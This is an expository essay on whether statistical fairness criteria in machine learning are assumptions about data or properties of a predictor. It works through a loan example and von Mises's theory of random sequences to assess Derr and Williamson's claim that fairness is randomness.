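# Is fairness in machine learning an assumption about the data or a property of the algorithm?

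## What fairness criteria measure and what a modelling assumption is

Computer scientists, statisticians and philosophers who study fairness in machine learning ask when predictions about people treat a group unfairly. These predictions inform decisions about loans, jobs, college places and bail. Researchers have mostly approached the question by defining a statistical condition, called a fairness criterion, and checking whether a prediction program meets it.

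Suppose a bank uses a program to predict which applicants will repay a loan. The program reads an applicant's income, employment and credit history and returns a yes or a no, and someone at the bank says it is fair to women. That claim could be about the code, meaning the steps that lead from the applicant's information to the decision. It could be about the data, meaning who applied, how many of them were women, and who repaid. It could also be about the code and data together, in which case the same program might be fair at this bank and unfair at another. Researchers disagree about which it is, and an auditor needs an answer before deciding what to inspect.

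The program is a predictor, a rule that turns a person's recorded details into a score or a yes-or-no prediction. The label is the recorded outcome the bank uses to train or test the predictor, here whether the borrower repaid. A sensitive group is one the predictor has to be fair to, such as women. A group's base rate is the share of its members with a positive label. If 60 of 100 men repay, the base rate among men is 60 per cent.

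A label always reflects someone's choice of what to record. In the *Classification* chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022) warn that "default" has no single clear definition. In the US Federal Reserve data they analyse, the closest measure is whether a person fell 90 days or more behind on an account, or acquired a public record item or a new collection agency account.

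### Three criteria and one table

Barocas and colleagues reduce dozens of published criteria to essentially three. Write Ŷ for the prediction (1 for yes, 0 for no), Y for the label and S for the group. The sign ⊥ means "is statistically independent of": learning one quantity leaves the probabilities of the other where they were. A vertical bar means "among people with the same". The criteria are then:

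- Independence, Ŷ ⊥ S: positive predictions are equally frequent in every group.
- Separation, Ŷ ⊥ S | Y: among people with the same label, predictions are equally frequent in every group.
- Sufficiency, Y ⊥ S | Ŷ: among people with the same prediction, labels are equally frequent in every group.

The capital letter in "Independence" distinguishes the criterion from the general statistical concept of independence, which all three criteria use.

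Suppose the bank tests its predictor on 200 applicants, 100 men and 100 women. It lends to all of them regardless of the prediction and waits to see who repays.

| Group | Label | Prediction yes (Ŷ = 1) | Prediction no (Ŷ = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Repaid | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Men | Defaulted | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Women | Repaid | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Women | Defaulted | 15 | 45 | 60 |

Independence requires the rate of yes predictions to be the same for all men as for all women. It fails here because 55 of the 100 men have a yes, but only 45 of the 100 women do. A looser version, which some writers connect with the 80 per cent rule in US discrimination law, allows a ratio between the two rates of 0.8 or more. The predictor would narrowly pass that test, since 45/55 is about 0.82.

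Separation holds exactly here, because men and women with the same outcome got a yes at the same rate. Among the people who repaid, 45 of 60 men and 30 of 40 women got a yes, which is 75 per cent of each group. Among those who defaulted, 10 of 40 men and 15 of 60 women got a yes, which is 25 per cent of each group.

Sufficiency requires that men and women who receive the same prediction repay at the same rate. It fails here for both predictions. Among people with a yes, 45 of 55 men (82 per cent) and 30 of 45 women (67 per cent) repaid. Among people with a no, 15 of 45 men (33 per cent) and 10 of 55 women (18 per cent) repaid.

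The predictor therefore passes one criterion and fails the other two on the same applicants. No predictor could pass all three on these applicants, because the base rates differ (60 and 40 per cent).

People care about the criteria for different reasons. Independence matters to someone who thinks men and women have an equal claim to credit. Separation matters to applicants the bank turns away who would have repaid, because it requires that mistake to be equally common among men and women. A loan officer who takes a yes to mean "about four in five of these people repay" is relying on Sufficiency, and that rate is wrong for the women in the table.

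*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) calls the field's terminology wildly inconsistent, and the names of the fairness criteria are an example. Independence is also called demographic parity or statistical parity. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes, 2020) calls Separation equality of odds. Predictive parity is the half of Sufficiency that applies to people who receive a positive prediction.

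Many predictors return a score, and the definitions still apply with the score in place of Ŷ. Sufficiency then means that at every score level, the same share of men and women repay. This is close to calibration by group, under which 70 per cent of men and 70 per cent of women with a score of 0.7 repay. *Classification* proves that renaming the score values is enough to turn a score that satisfies Sufficiency into one that is calibrated by group. If a bank then applies a cut-off to get a yes or no, the result will typically no longer satisfy Sufficiency.

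All the percentages above come from the eight counts in the table. Barocas and colleagues describe the criteria as properties of the joint distribution of group, label and prediction, so when each of these has two values, eight numbers are enough to check every criterion. An auditor who has these numbers doesn't need the code, but the code alone is not enough. Reading it can establish, for instance, that the program never looks up an applicant's gender, but this doesn't guarantee any of the three criteria, because other details can stand in for gender. Barocas and colleagues give the example of browsing history, where women are only slightly more likely than men to visit a particular website, but a long list of such visits identifies gender rather well.

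### From a count to an assumption

We can use the table to describe these 200 people without a theory of how they came to apply. Berk and Freedman (2001), in *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments*, give the example of a shelter for victims of spouse abuse. Staff who only want to plan for the women now living there can count how many want a restraining order. If they want to draw conclusions about future residents or another shelter, they need an account of how women come to be in the shelter. The bank needs a similar account of its applicants, because it built its predictor for people whose repayments it does not yet know.

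A modelling assumption is a statement about how data arise that someone adopts to draw conclusions from them. It may be true or false, and sometimes an analyst can test it, but the data in hand do not force anyone to adopt it. Berk and Freedman's "Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments" argues that a researcher who applies the usual formula for a margin of error makes a claim about the social world, whether or not the researcher notices.

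The most common modelling assumption in machine learning is that data points are i.i.d., independent and identically distributed. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, describes this as assuming that each data point is drawn from the same underlying distribution. Past and future data are both supposed to come from this data-generating distribution. Hardt and Recht call it "a theoretical construct", and the bank has never observed it, only a file of applicants.

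Let zᵢ be the record of applicant i, which consists of what the bank knows about the person, the person's group and the label. "Identically distributed" means that every zᵢ follows the same distribution P. "Independent" means that the probability of the whole file is the product of the probabilities of its records, P(z₁) × P(z₂) × … × P(zₙ), so no applicant's record gives any information about another's. A set of *Lecture notes* (2026) on learning theory gives a simple example of each condition failing. The data are not identically distributed if pictures of toads turn up in a collection of cats and dogs, and they are not independent if the same picture turns up several times.

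The two halves do different work. Suppose that every applicant has the same probability p of getting a yes. Then the expected share of yeses in a sample is p, even if the applicants influence one another. This is what the assumption of a common distribution buys: the sample is about the right quantity. Without it a larger sample is no cure, since the share may settle on a figure that was correct for past applicants and is wrong for the next ones. Lending has a well-known case of this, which Mitchell and colleagues describe under the name of selective labels. A bank normally learns about repayment only from people to whom it granted a loan, and then applies its predictor to everybody who asks for one. (The invented bank avoided the problem by lending to all 200.)

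When data points are independent, the sample share has a standard error, or typical error, of √(p(1 − p)/n), which shrinks towards zero as the number n of applicants grows. Without independence, the error may be larger or may not shrink at all. For example, if someone copies one applicant's record a hundred times, the share of yeses will be either 0 or 100 per cent, and another thousand copies will not make it more accurate.

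Less extreme failures matter too. Berk and Freedman imagine probation officers who cite probationers for violations, with 17 citations in 100 cases. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.038. But suppose that issuing a citation makes the officer stricter, so that the chance of a citation is 0.50 in the next case and 0.10 otherwise. Their simulation then gives a correct standard error of 0.058, about 50% larger. In another version, the officer bases each decision on one of the last four cases. The standard error rises to 0.062, but the correlation between neighbouring cases is only about 0.12, so an analyst would probably not notice the problem.

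Borrowers can also be linked. Mitchell and colleagues point out that refusing a loan to one family member may affect whether another can repay. In the table, 45 per cent of women have a yes. The usual formula gives that figure a standard error of about 5 percentage points, but this estimate is only as reliable as the assumption that the bank's applicants are independent of one another.

Writers disagree about how reasonable the assumption is. The *Lecture notes* treat both halves of it as reasonable when the data set is clean and well curated. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, opens a chapter on the limitations and pitfalls of classical learning from a batch of data with the assumption. Berk and Freedman think that independence will always be difficult to justify for the kind of social data they discuss. The view in the *Lecture notes* seems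 right for photographs of cats, but probation officers and borrowers react to what happened before, and cleaning the data won't remove that dependence.

The independence in i.i.d. is different from the criterion Independence, though the two are easy to confuse. In a data file with one row per applicant, the i.i.d. assumption is about how the rows relate to each other, while Independence is about how two columns, prediction and group, relate. Either can hold without the other. The bank's 200 applicants might be i.i.d., and the predictor would still output yes for more men than women.

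### Before and after the prediction

In *Fairness and Randomness in Machine Learning*, Derr and Williamson (2022 preprint; journal version 2024) connect assumptions about data with requirements on predictions. They call the assumptions ex ante (before the predictions are made) and the requirements ex post (afterwards).

The bank could assume ex ante that repayment is independent of gender among its applicants, Y ⊥ S. The base rates of 60 and 40 per cent in the test are evidence against this assumption. The bank could still require ex post that predictions be independent of gender, Ŷ ⊥ S, by moving the cut-offs until 50 men and 50 women receive a positive prediction. The predictions can therefore meet the requirement even if the assumption about the applicants is false.

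In writing about lotteries, "ex ante" and "ex post" have another sense. A coin flip between two equal candidates for a job is fair ex ante, because each had the same chance, but not fair ex post, because only one of them gets the job. This sense fits the argument in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) that a lottery is the best way to respect people's claims when more of them deserve a good than can receive it. It also fits the view in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (Singh, Kempe and Joachims, 2021) that always ranking one of two nearly equal candidates first is highly unfair.

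### What the dispute is about

Many people use "fairness" to mean something other than equal frequencies across groups. Individual fairness requires that two people who are similar with respect to the task receive similar outcomes. Singh and colleagues find this highly desirable but hard to define, because it depends on what counts as similar. Causal accounts concern questions such as whether the bank would have accepted an applicant had she been a man. Other accounts concern procedure, for example whether the bank can justify the outcome it chose to predict and whether an applicant can contest a refusal. Two banks with the same eight counts could differ on all of these points. The dispute over whether fairness is an assumption or a property is narrower and concerns Independence, Separation and Sufficiency.

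Derr and Williamson treat fairness as an assumption about data because the fairness criteria state the same mathematical condition as randomness relative to the sensitive groups. Another answer is close to the definitions in *Classification*. If the criteria are properties of a joint distribution, fairness belongs to a predictor paired with a distribution, and the bank has to say which applicants it means before it can call its program fair.

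In both everyday speech and technical writing, people call the predictor alone fair or unfair. Del Barrio and colleagues report that statisticians call an algorithm fair when its outcome does not depend on the sensitive variable, although the formulas they then give describe probabilities in a population. The remaining answer is that the bank itself is fair or unfair, as the institution that decides who gets the money. Barocas and colleagues lean this way in their preface. They make institutional decision making their object of study, and write that none of the three criteria is "sufficient to support conclusive claims of fairness".

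## Von Mises's theory of random sequences

Independence, Separation and Sufficiency all rely on statistical independence (written ⊥). Its usual definition comes from Andrei Kolmogorov, the Russian mathematician who published the standard axioms of probability in 1933. Two events A and B are independent if P(A ∩ B) = P(A)P(B), where A ∩ B means that both happen. Independence therefore depends on the probabilities as well as the events, so the same two events can be independent under some probabilities but not others.

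Suppose someone throws a die. Let A be a throw of 1 or 2, and B a throw of 2 or 3, so that both happen only on a 2. On a fair six-sided die, A and B each have probability 1/3. The product is 1/9, but the probability of a 2 is 1/6, so the events are dependent. On a fair four-sided die, A and B each have probability 1/2. The product is 1/4, which is also the probability of a 2, so they are independent. A six-sided die would give the same result if someone loaded it so that 5 and 6 never came up and the other four faces were equally likely. (Derr and Williamson use loaded dice as well, but the die in their preprint does not make A and B independent, and the one in their journal version makes B certain, which makes independence trivial.)

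Derr and Williamson conclude that Kolmogorov's formula has no fixed meaning until someone explains what the probabilities are. In the bank's case, P could be a share of the 200 applicants, a feature of a data-generating distribution that nobody has observed, or a loan officer's degree of belief. Kolmogorov meant his axioms as pure mathematics and left this open. He referred readers to Richard von Mises for the connection with the world. Von Mises, an applied mathematician, had proposed a different foundation for probability in 1919, and Derr and Williamson turn to his work.

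### Collectives

Von Mises thought probability was about things that happen again and again, such as coin tosses, collisions of gas molecules and births. Zaffora Blando's *From von Mises' Impossibility of a Gambling System to Probabilistic Martingales* (2015) quotes his example of a question outside the theory, whether Germany will at some time go to war with Liberia. Von Mises began with two observations about games of chance. The share of heads in a long series of tosses stabilizes, and the betting systems that gamblers at Monte Carlo keep inventing do not work.

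He turned these observations into a definition. Take an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, and a stated set of selection rules, each of which picks out infinitely many places in the sequence. The sequence is a collective with respect to that set if it meets two conditions:

1. The share of 1s among the first n places approaches a limit p as n grows.
2. For every rule in the set, the share of 1s among the places it selects approaches the same limit p.

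The limit p is then the probability of a 1. A sequence that is not a collective has no probabilities in this theory, even if its frequencies converge.

The second condition is about a gambler who may choose when to bet. Suppose that 1 means heads, p is 1/2, and the gambler always bets the same sum on heads at even odds. If the tosses form a collective, none of the stated rules for choosing tosses will let the gambler win more than half of the bets in the long run. Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen (2009), in *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness*, contrast this with the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … Its limiting frequency is also 1/2, but a gambler who bets only on odd-numbered tosses wins every time.

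Whether a sequence is random therefore depends on the rules. The alternating sequence passes the rule "every third place", which picks out 1, 0, 1, 0, … again, but fails the rule "every odd place". It is a collective with respect to a set that contains only "every third place", but not if the set also contains "every odd place".

Von Mises let a rule depend on earlier results, as in "bet after every head", but not on the result it was about to select. Derr and Williamson use a narrower version in which a rule is a list of positions fixed in advance. This suits their purpose because a sensitive group, which picks out some people from a list of applicants, can then serve as a rule.

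### The link to Kolmogorov's formula

Two theorems in Derr and Williamson's appendix connect the second condition with P(A ∩ B) = P(A)P(B). They use natural density, the long-run share of places that belong to a set. For example, the even numbers have natural density 1/2, and the multiples of three have 1/3. Below, d is natural density, X is the set of places where the sequence has a 1, and R is the set of places that a rule selects.

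By the first theorem, if the sequence is a collective with respect to the rule, and the rule's frequency converges to a limit d(R), then d(X ∩ R) = d(X)d(R). This is Kolmogorov's equation with densities in place of probabilities.

The second theorem is the converse. If d(X ∩ R) = d(X)d(R) and d(R) > 0, then selecting by the rule leaves the limiting frequency of 1s unchanged.

Both proofs come from one identity. Among the first n places, let r be the number that the rule selects, and let b be the number that it selects and that also hold a 1. Then

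b/n = (b/r) × (r/n).

For the first theorem, b/r is the share of 1s among the selected places, and it approaches d(X) because the sequence is a collective. By assumption, r/n approaches d(R). The product of the two, b/n, therefore approaches d(X)d(R). Since b/n also approaches d(X ∩ R) by definition, the two limits are equal. For the second theorem, b/r equals b/n divided by r/n, so it approaches d(X)d(R)/d(R) = d(X), provided that d(R) is not zero.

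Both conditions matter. A rule that selects places 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on has density zero because the square numbers thin out, so d(X ∩ R) = d(X)d(R) holds as 0 = 0 whatever stands in those places. Every square place could contain a 1 without changing the sequence's limiting frequency. Kolmogorov's equation would still hold, but a gambler who bet on 1 only at those places would win every time. If a rule instead selects place 1, skips 2 and 3, selects 4 to 7, skips 8 to 15 and so on, the share of places selected keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds. The rule then has no density and the equation is undefined, although von Mises's condition still makes sense.

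The theorems do not make the two theories equivalent. Kolmogorov's probabilities add up over infinitely many separate events. Natural density does not, because each single place in a sequence has density zero but all the places together have density one. Derr and Williamson describe the two notions of independence as special cases of a more general one. The notions also differ in interpretation, since Kolmogorov's independence holds between events, such as the A and B of the die, while von Mises accepted independence only between whole sequences of repeated results.

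### Penguins with flu

Like von Mises's theory, the i.i.d. assumption is a statement about randomness that uses independence. Derr and Williamson use a colony of penguins to explain how the two differ. The penguins are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and each one's sex and whether it has flu are recorded. In von Mises's sense, flu is random with respect to sex if it is as frequent among penguins of one sex as in the whole colony. This statement compares two lists of facts about the same birds.

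Under the i.i.d. assumption, each penguin has its own random variable for flu. This makes the penguins random with respect to one another, without reference to sex. Derr and Williamson call von Mises's kind of randomness horizontal and the i.i.d. kind vertical.

Either kind of randomness can occur without the other. Suppose that flu spreads between neighbouring penguins but infects males and females equally often. Flu is then random with respect to sex, but the penguins are not independent of one another. Conversely, the bank's applicants could be i.i.d. even though more men than women received a yes. Good grounds for the i.i.d. assumption therefore do not show whether a group differs from the rest.

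Derr and Williamson think the important difference is that horizontal randomness is always explicitly relative to something, here sex, while the i.i.d. assumption is not. Von Mises's definition still requires someone to choose the selection rules, and most objections to his theory have been about that choice.

### Which rules to allow

Von Mises never said exactly which selection rules count. In 1933 the German mathematician Erich Kamke argued that, as a result, there were no collectives at all. Zaffora Blando sets out his proof. For any sequence in which both 0 and 1 occur infinitely often, one of the possible lists of places contains exactly the places where the sequence has a 1. If that list is the selection rule, the frequency of 1s in the selection is 1, and for a collective p would have to be 1 as well. But another list contains exactly the places with a 0, so by the same reasoning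 p would also have to be 0, which is a contradiction.

If every rule is allowed, the only sequences that satisfy both demands are those that eventually repeat one symbol forever, and they are useless for describing chance.

Kamke's rule looks like cheating, since a gambler could write down the list only after seeing all the results. The logician Michiel van Lambalgen has defended von Mises on these grounds. Von Mises leaned towards constructivism, the view that a mathematical object exists only once someone has a way to construct it, and on that view Kamke's list is not available when the gambler has to bet. Zaffora Blando finds this reply incomplete because it requires mathematicians to give up classical mathematics and still doesn't prove that collectives exist. It helps even less with the narrower version of the theory, in which a rule is just a fixed list of places, because Kamke's list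 is as fixed as any other. Derr and Williamson accept Kamke's conclusion and require a stated set of rules that doesn't include every possible rule.

Abraham Wald, a mathematician in Vienna, supplied the missing proof in the 1930s. He showed that collectives exist for every p between 0 and 1 and every countable set of rules, meaning a set whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. He thought countably many rules were enough, because anyone stating a rule must use some language, and a language with countably many symbols has only countably many formulas.

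Bienvenu and colleagues explain how Wald built such a sequence when p is 1/2 and the number of rules is finite. He grouped the places by which rules select them and filled each group with 1, 0, 1, 0, … in order. With the single rule "every odd place", the odd and even places each get their own alternating sequence, and together these make 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, … Half of all places hold a 1, as do half of the odd places. For infinitely many rules, Wald introduced them one at a time, so far apart that each change was too small to affect the limit.

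The result can also be proved using i.i.d. coin tosses. If a rule looks only at earlier tosses, the tosses it selects are again i.i.d. with the same p, so their frequency converges to p with probability 1. Each rule therefore fails with probability zero, and the probability that any of countably many rules fails is also zero. This proof does not extend to the penguins, because selecting by sex uses a fact about the same bird whose flu is in question, not just earlier birds.

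Von Mises welcomed Wald's result and stopped looking for one correct set of rules. According to Zaffora Blando, he now thought that each problem calls for its own countable set, made up of the rules the calculation needs. She doubts that it is always obvious which rules those are. Derr and Williamson adopt this later position and add that the rules must be chosen before the data are seen. Anyone who has already seen a sequence can find rules that it passes. The alternating sequence, for example, passes the rule "every third place".

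The American logician Alonzo Church wanted a definition that did not vary from problem to problem. In 1940 he proposed to allow exactly the computable rules, those that a step-by-step procedure can carry out. He argued that a roulette player has no use for a system that exists in theory but nobody can calculate. There are only countably many computable rules, so Wald's theorem guarantees that the collectives exist. *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009) credits Church with the first precise definition of a random sequence.

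### Ville's counterexample

Wald's and Church's repairs allow enough sequences, but perhaps too many. Jean Ville, a French mathematician who was in Vienna when Wald first presented his ideas, pointed out that a fair coin's share of heads should swing above and below 1/2 as it converges to 1/2. Ville proved that for any countable set of rules there is a sequence that passes all of them and has limiting frequency 1/2, yet has at least as many 1s as 0s at every point.

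Bienvenu and colleagues observe that Wald's own construction has this defect. In 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, … the counts of 1s and 0s are equal after every fourth place, and the 0s never outnumber the 1s. A gambler can wait until the counts are equal, bet on a 1 and win every time. We could exclude this sequence by adding the waiting rule to the set, but Ville's theorem applies to the larger set too. If the set includes a waiting rule for every possible lead of 1s over 0s and for every starting point, the lead in Ville's sequence must grow without limit, though too slowly to affect the frequency. A gambler who bets one euro on a 1 at every place never drops below the starting sum and eventually wins any amount, even though the average gain per bet shrinks to zero.

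Ville proposed replacing selection rules with betting strategies, which he called martingales, where the gambler may also vary the stake. Wald and von Mises were not persuaded. At a meeting in Geneva in 1937, Wald complained that critics who had attacked the theory for excluding some sequences now attacked it for not excluding enough. Von Mises accepted the theorem but saw no reason to change his theory.

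Ville's objection is serious for defining a random sequence, but it matters much less for the three fairness criteria, which are only about frequencies. If a bank's predictions had the same defect as Ville's sequence, men and women could still receive a yes equally often in the long run.

In 1966 the Swedish mathematician Per Martin-Löf gave a definition that excludes Ville's sequences. Roughly, a sequence is random if no computer program can show that it belongs to a set of probability zero. The program receives a bound, say 0.001, and lists opening strings of 0s and 1s whose total probability is at most that bound. If it can do this for every bound, and the sequence always begins with one of the listed strings, the sequence is not random. Ville's sequence fails this test because its 1s never fall behind its 0s, and a program can list all the strings of a given length with that property.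 These make up half of all strings of length 2 and about 8 per cent of those of length 100, and their share approaches zero as the length increases.

Wald had come close to this in his reply to the critics in Geneva. He suggested adding rules that, with probability 1, select only finitely many places, and excluding any sequence from which such a rule selects infinitely many. Bienvenu and colleagues note that if the rules are computable, the sequences that remain are exactly Martin-Löf's random sequences.

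Every sequence that is random in Martin-Löf's sense also passes all of Church's rules, but the converse is false. Derr and Williamson nevertheless do not treat Martin-Löf's definition as the right one for statistics, because they see no reason why computability should determine which patterns matter in a given problem. They seem to be right about the penguins, because a biologist who wants to know whether flu varies with sex does not need to know whether a program could print the list of the colony's females. Zaffora Blando does not reject algorithmic definitions, but she too doubts that any one of them is uniquely correct.

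### Limits that nobody observes

Even if everyone agreed on the rules, the first condition would remain a problem, because a limiting frequency belongs to an endless sequence and no finite record determines it. In the bank's test, 45 of 100 women received a yes. The limit would be 1 if every later woman received a yes and 0 if every later woman received a no. The record is also compatible with a sequence whose frequency never settles. A finite record doesn't settle comparisons between groups either, since women's rate could be below men's at every point in time and still have the same limit, provided the gap shrank toward zero.

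The limit also depends on the order of the sequence. Relisting the members of the alternating sequence with two 1s for every 0 changes the frequency of 1s from 1/2 to 2/3. Each member still appears exactly once, since neither symbol ever runs out. Coin tosses and loan applications have an order in time, but penguins in a colony have no order until someone numbers them. Derr and Williamson acknowledge in a footnote that the definition needs an order.

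They also acknowledge that the theory describes infinite sequences, while data are finite. To apply it, they assume that the observed frequency in a long enough record is close to the limit, an assumption they call "crucial and debatable". In defence, they argue that von Mises states his idealisation openly, whereas Kolmogorov's axioms contain no statement about how probabilities relate to observations. Von Mises himself compared infinite sequences to the infinite lines of geometry, which surveyors use even though they have never seen one.

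Openness is an advantage because a reader can see what to dispute, but an analyst still can't tell from von Mises's two conditions how long a record has to be. A sequence can begin with a million 1s and still have a limiting frequency of 1/2. Despite its faults, the i.i.d. assumption gave the women's 45 per cent a standard error of about 5 percentage points. To get such a figure from von Mises's conditions, the analyst has to add an assumption about how quickly the frequency approaches its limit.

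## The view that fairness is a modelling assumption

Derr and Williamson use von Mises's theory to argue that fairness is a modelling assumption. They reach this conclusion in five steps:

1. A sensitive group is a selection rule, because it picks out places in a list of applicants.
2. A sequence of 0s and 1s is fair to a set of groups if the frequency of 1s inside each group is the same as in the whole sequence. If half of all applicants get a yes, half of the women must get one.
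3. This is also von Mises's condition for randomness relative to those groups. A sequence with a limiting frequency is therefore fair to a set of groups if and only if it is random relative to them. This is their Proposition 1, which has the title "Randomness is fairness. Fairness is randomness."
4. Randomness is something a modeller assumes in order to draw conclusions from data.
5. So fairness is a modelling assumption. And since people choose a definition of fairness on ethical grounds, randomness is an ethical choice.

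The definition of fairness in this argument doesn't fix which sequence to test, and each of the three criteria comes from a different choice. Independence is about the predictions for all applicants. Separation is about the predictions for people with the same label, and Sufficiency is about the labels of people with the same prediction. Here are the sequences for the 200 applicants in the bank's test, with observed shares in place of limiting frequencies:

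| Criterion | Sequence | 1s overall | 1s among men | 1s among women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Predictions for all 200 applicants | 50% | 55% | 45% |
| Separation | Predictions for the 100 who repaid | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Separation | Predictions for the 100 who defaulted | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Sufficiency | Labels of the 100 with a yes | 75% | 82% | 67% |
| Sufficiency | Labels of the 100 with a no | 25% | 33% | 18% |

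Separation and Sufficiency need two sequences each, because there are two labels and two predictions.

Von Mises's gambler fits Independence and Sufficiency well. A gambler who knows an applicant's gender can bet on the bank's decision or, once the bank has decided, on whether the applicant will repay. Separation is harder to picture this way, since a gambler betting only on applicants who will repay would have to know the labels in advance. The frequencies still exist, but nobody can compute them until the loans have been repaid or defaulted on.

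Fairness to each group on a list does not imply fairness to their overlaps, as Derr and Williamson point out in a footnote. Suppose that 25 younger women, 25 older women, 25 younger men and 25 older men apply, and the bank approves only the younger women and the older men. It has approved half of all applicants, half of the women and half of the older people, but none of the older women. An auditor will miss this unless "older women" is on the list of groups.

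In an appendix, Derr and Williamson try out their definitions on invented data. Each person has a single number x, which is about 1 on average for people with a positive label and about −1 for the rest. Group A consists of people with x between −2 and −1, and group B of people with x below −1.5 or above 1.5. A predictor turns x into a score, and the bank approves anyone whose score is above a cut-off. If both labels are equally common and the cut-off is 0.5, about 55 per cent of all people are approved, compared with about 35 per cent of group B and nobody in group A, so independence fails. The usual definitions would also have shown this. Derr and Williamson agree that their definitions are reinterpretations that leave existing fairness algorithms as they are, and they want to change how people understand the criteria.

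### Labels and predictions

Proposition 1 follows directly from the definitions, because "fair" and "random" are defined by the same equation. But the proposition is about one sequence at a time, and a bank has at least two, the labels and the predictions. An assumption about the data is normally about the labels, for instance that repayment does not depend on gender, while a demand for fairness is normally about the predictions. The following cases, each with 100 women and 100 men, show that either can hold without the other.

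| Case | Women and men who repay | Women and men approved | Is repayment random relative to gender? | Does Independence hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Biased predictor | 50 and 50 | 100 and 30 | Yes | No |
| (b) Everyone approved | 40 and 60 | 100 and 100 | No | Yes |
| (c) Perfect predictor, unequal base rates | 40 and 60 | 40 and 60 | No | No |
| (c) Perfect predictor, equal base rates | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 | Yes | Yes |

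In case (a), the assumption about the data is true, but the predictor is still unfair to men by the standard of Independence. It might use the applicant's gender, or a browsing history that reveals it. In case (b), the assumption is false, but the bank satisfies Independence by lending to everyone. It also satisfies Separation, because applicants with the same label get the same decision, but it fails Sufficiency, because 40 per cent of approved women repay, compared with 60 per cent of approved men.

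The assumption and the requirement are equivalent only in case (c). A perfect predictor's predictions are the same as the labels, so there is only one sequence, and Proposition 1 applies to it. Such a predictor satisfies Independence exactly when the base rates are equal. Nobody has a perfect predictor of repayment, and for any other predictor, we need a further argument to draw conclusions about the predictions from the labels.

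Suppose we make the stronger assumption that gender is independent of the combination of an applicant's label and the information given to the predictor. Then every predictor that uses only that information satisfies all three criteria, however it works inside. In that case, fairness would be an assumption about the data, and an auditor would have no reason to examine the predictor. But a bank could hardly defend this assumption, since income, employment and browsing history all differ between men and women.

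Derr and Williamson concede that in practice it is often unreasonable to assume random or fair data, and that people instead demand fairness of the predictions. If the assumption is usually false and people care about the demand, then fairness as practitioners use the word is mostly a requirement. Del Barrio and colleagues distinguish the requirement from the assumption from the start, noting that their conditions for fair learning do not imply that label and group are independent.

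### Does the status of an assumption carry over?

Even if we set labels aside and apply Proposition 1 to the predictions alone, the argument still depends on the step from "randomness is an assumption" to "fairness is an assumption", which has two problems.

The first concerns what modellers assume. Derr and Williamson support the claim that randomness is a modelling assumption by citing textbooks that take data to be i.i.d. But they also insist that i.i.d. randomness differs from von Mises's kind, and Proposition 1 is about von Mises's. A bank can assume that its applicants are i.i.d. while believing that 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women repay. The textbooks therefore don't show that modellers assume randomness relative to gender. Derr and Williamson would answer that modellers ought to replace the i.i.d. assumption with one that names the relevant groups. That may be good advice,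 but it doesn't establish that fairness already is an assumption.

The other problem is that "assumption" describes what someone does with a condition. For example, an economist might assume that men and women are approved for loans equally often to simplify a model of the credit market, a regulator might require this of banks, and an auditor might find it in a bank's records. Under Proposition 1, all three can say "random relative to gender" instead of "fair to women and men", but that doesn't turn the regulator's requirement into an assumption. If approval rates turn out to differ, the economist should change the model, while the regulator will tell the bank to change its decisions.

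Derr and Williamson also claim that randomness is an ethical choice however one defines it. This seems too strong, because whether the choice is ethical depends on its use. A biologist who asks whether flu is random relative to sex in a penguin colony picks a selection rule to answer a scientific question, and nobody's rights depend on it. But if a bank assumes that repayment is random relative to gender and sets a single interest rate for everyone, the assumption affects people, and the bank should be able to defend it on more than statistical grounds.

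Part of the argument survives these objections. Derr and Williamson explain in a footnote that by the ethical choice they mean choosing a fairness criterion and the groups. Anyone who uses von Mises's theory has to make the same two choices, described there as choosing which sequence to test and which selection rules to allow. Neither choice follows from a theorem. If the bank's list of groups includes gender but not age, someone decided that. The claim that the predictions are random is incomplete without the list, and so is the claim that they are fair.

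This more modest conclusion is also the more prominent one in the published version. The abstract of the 2022 preprint presents fairness and randomness as modelling assumptions. For the journal, Derr and Williamson wrote a new abstract that omits this and concludes that being fair is "precisely as hard" as defining randomness, since both require a choice with no universally right answer. They still call fairness a modelling assumption in the body of the article.

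Of von Mises's two conditions for a collective, only the second, that frequencies stay stable under selection, is about randomness. *A unified interpretation of probability* (2026) argues that his theory can do without this condition, because Kolmogorov's axioms follow from limiting frequencies alone. If that is right, someone could accept frequencies as the meaning of probability without defining randomness. The fairness criteria would still apply, since a bank can compare the frequency among women with the overall frequency whatever the comparison is called. But the argument that fairness is an assumption because randomness is one would lack its premise.

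Fairness can depend on assumptions about the data without itself being an assumption. Del Barrio and colleagues choose a fairness criterion according to how they model bias entering the data. Independence suits one of their models and Separation suits another. Separation works especially well when the true outcomes of past decisions are available. Here the bank first makes an assumption about the source of the bias and then chooses what to require of its predictor. The requirement is distinct from the assumption, although it will be unsuitable if the assumption is wrong.

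A bank that promises to approve men and women equally often next year also relies on an assumption, but so does anyone who forecasts a frequency, even one unrelated to fairness.

Derr and Williamson limit their thesis to Independence, Separation and Sufficiency, and they state that statistical independence is not the same as fairness in general. They treat the equivalence of fairness and randomness as a sign that these criteria are flawed, since it holds only because the field has a "reductionist" view of fairness. Someone who thinks that a fair bank must give reasons for a refusal therefore need not accept that fairness is randomness.

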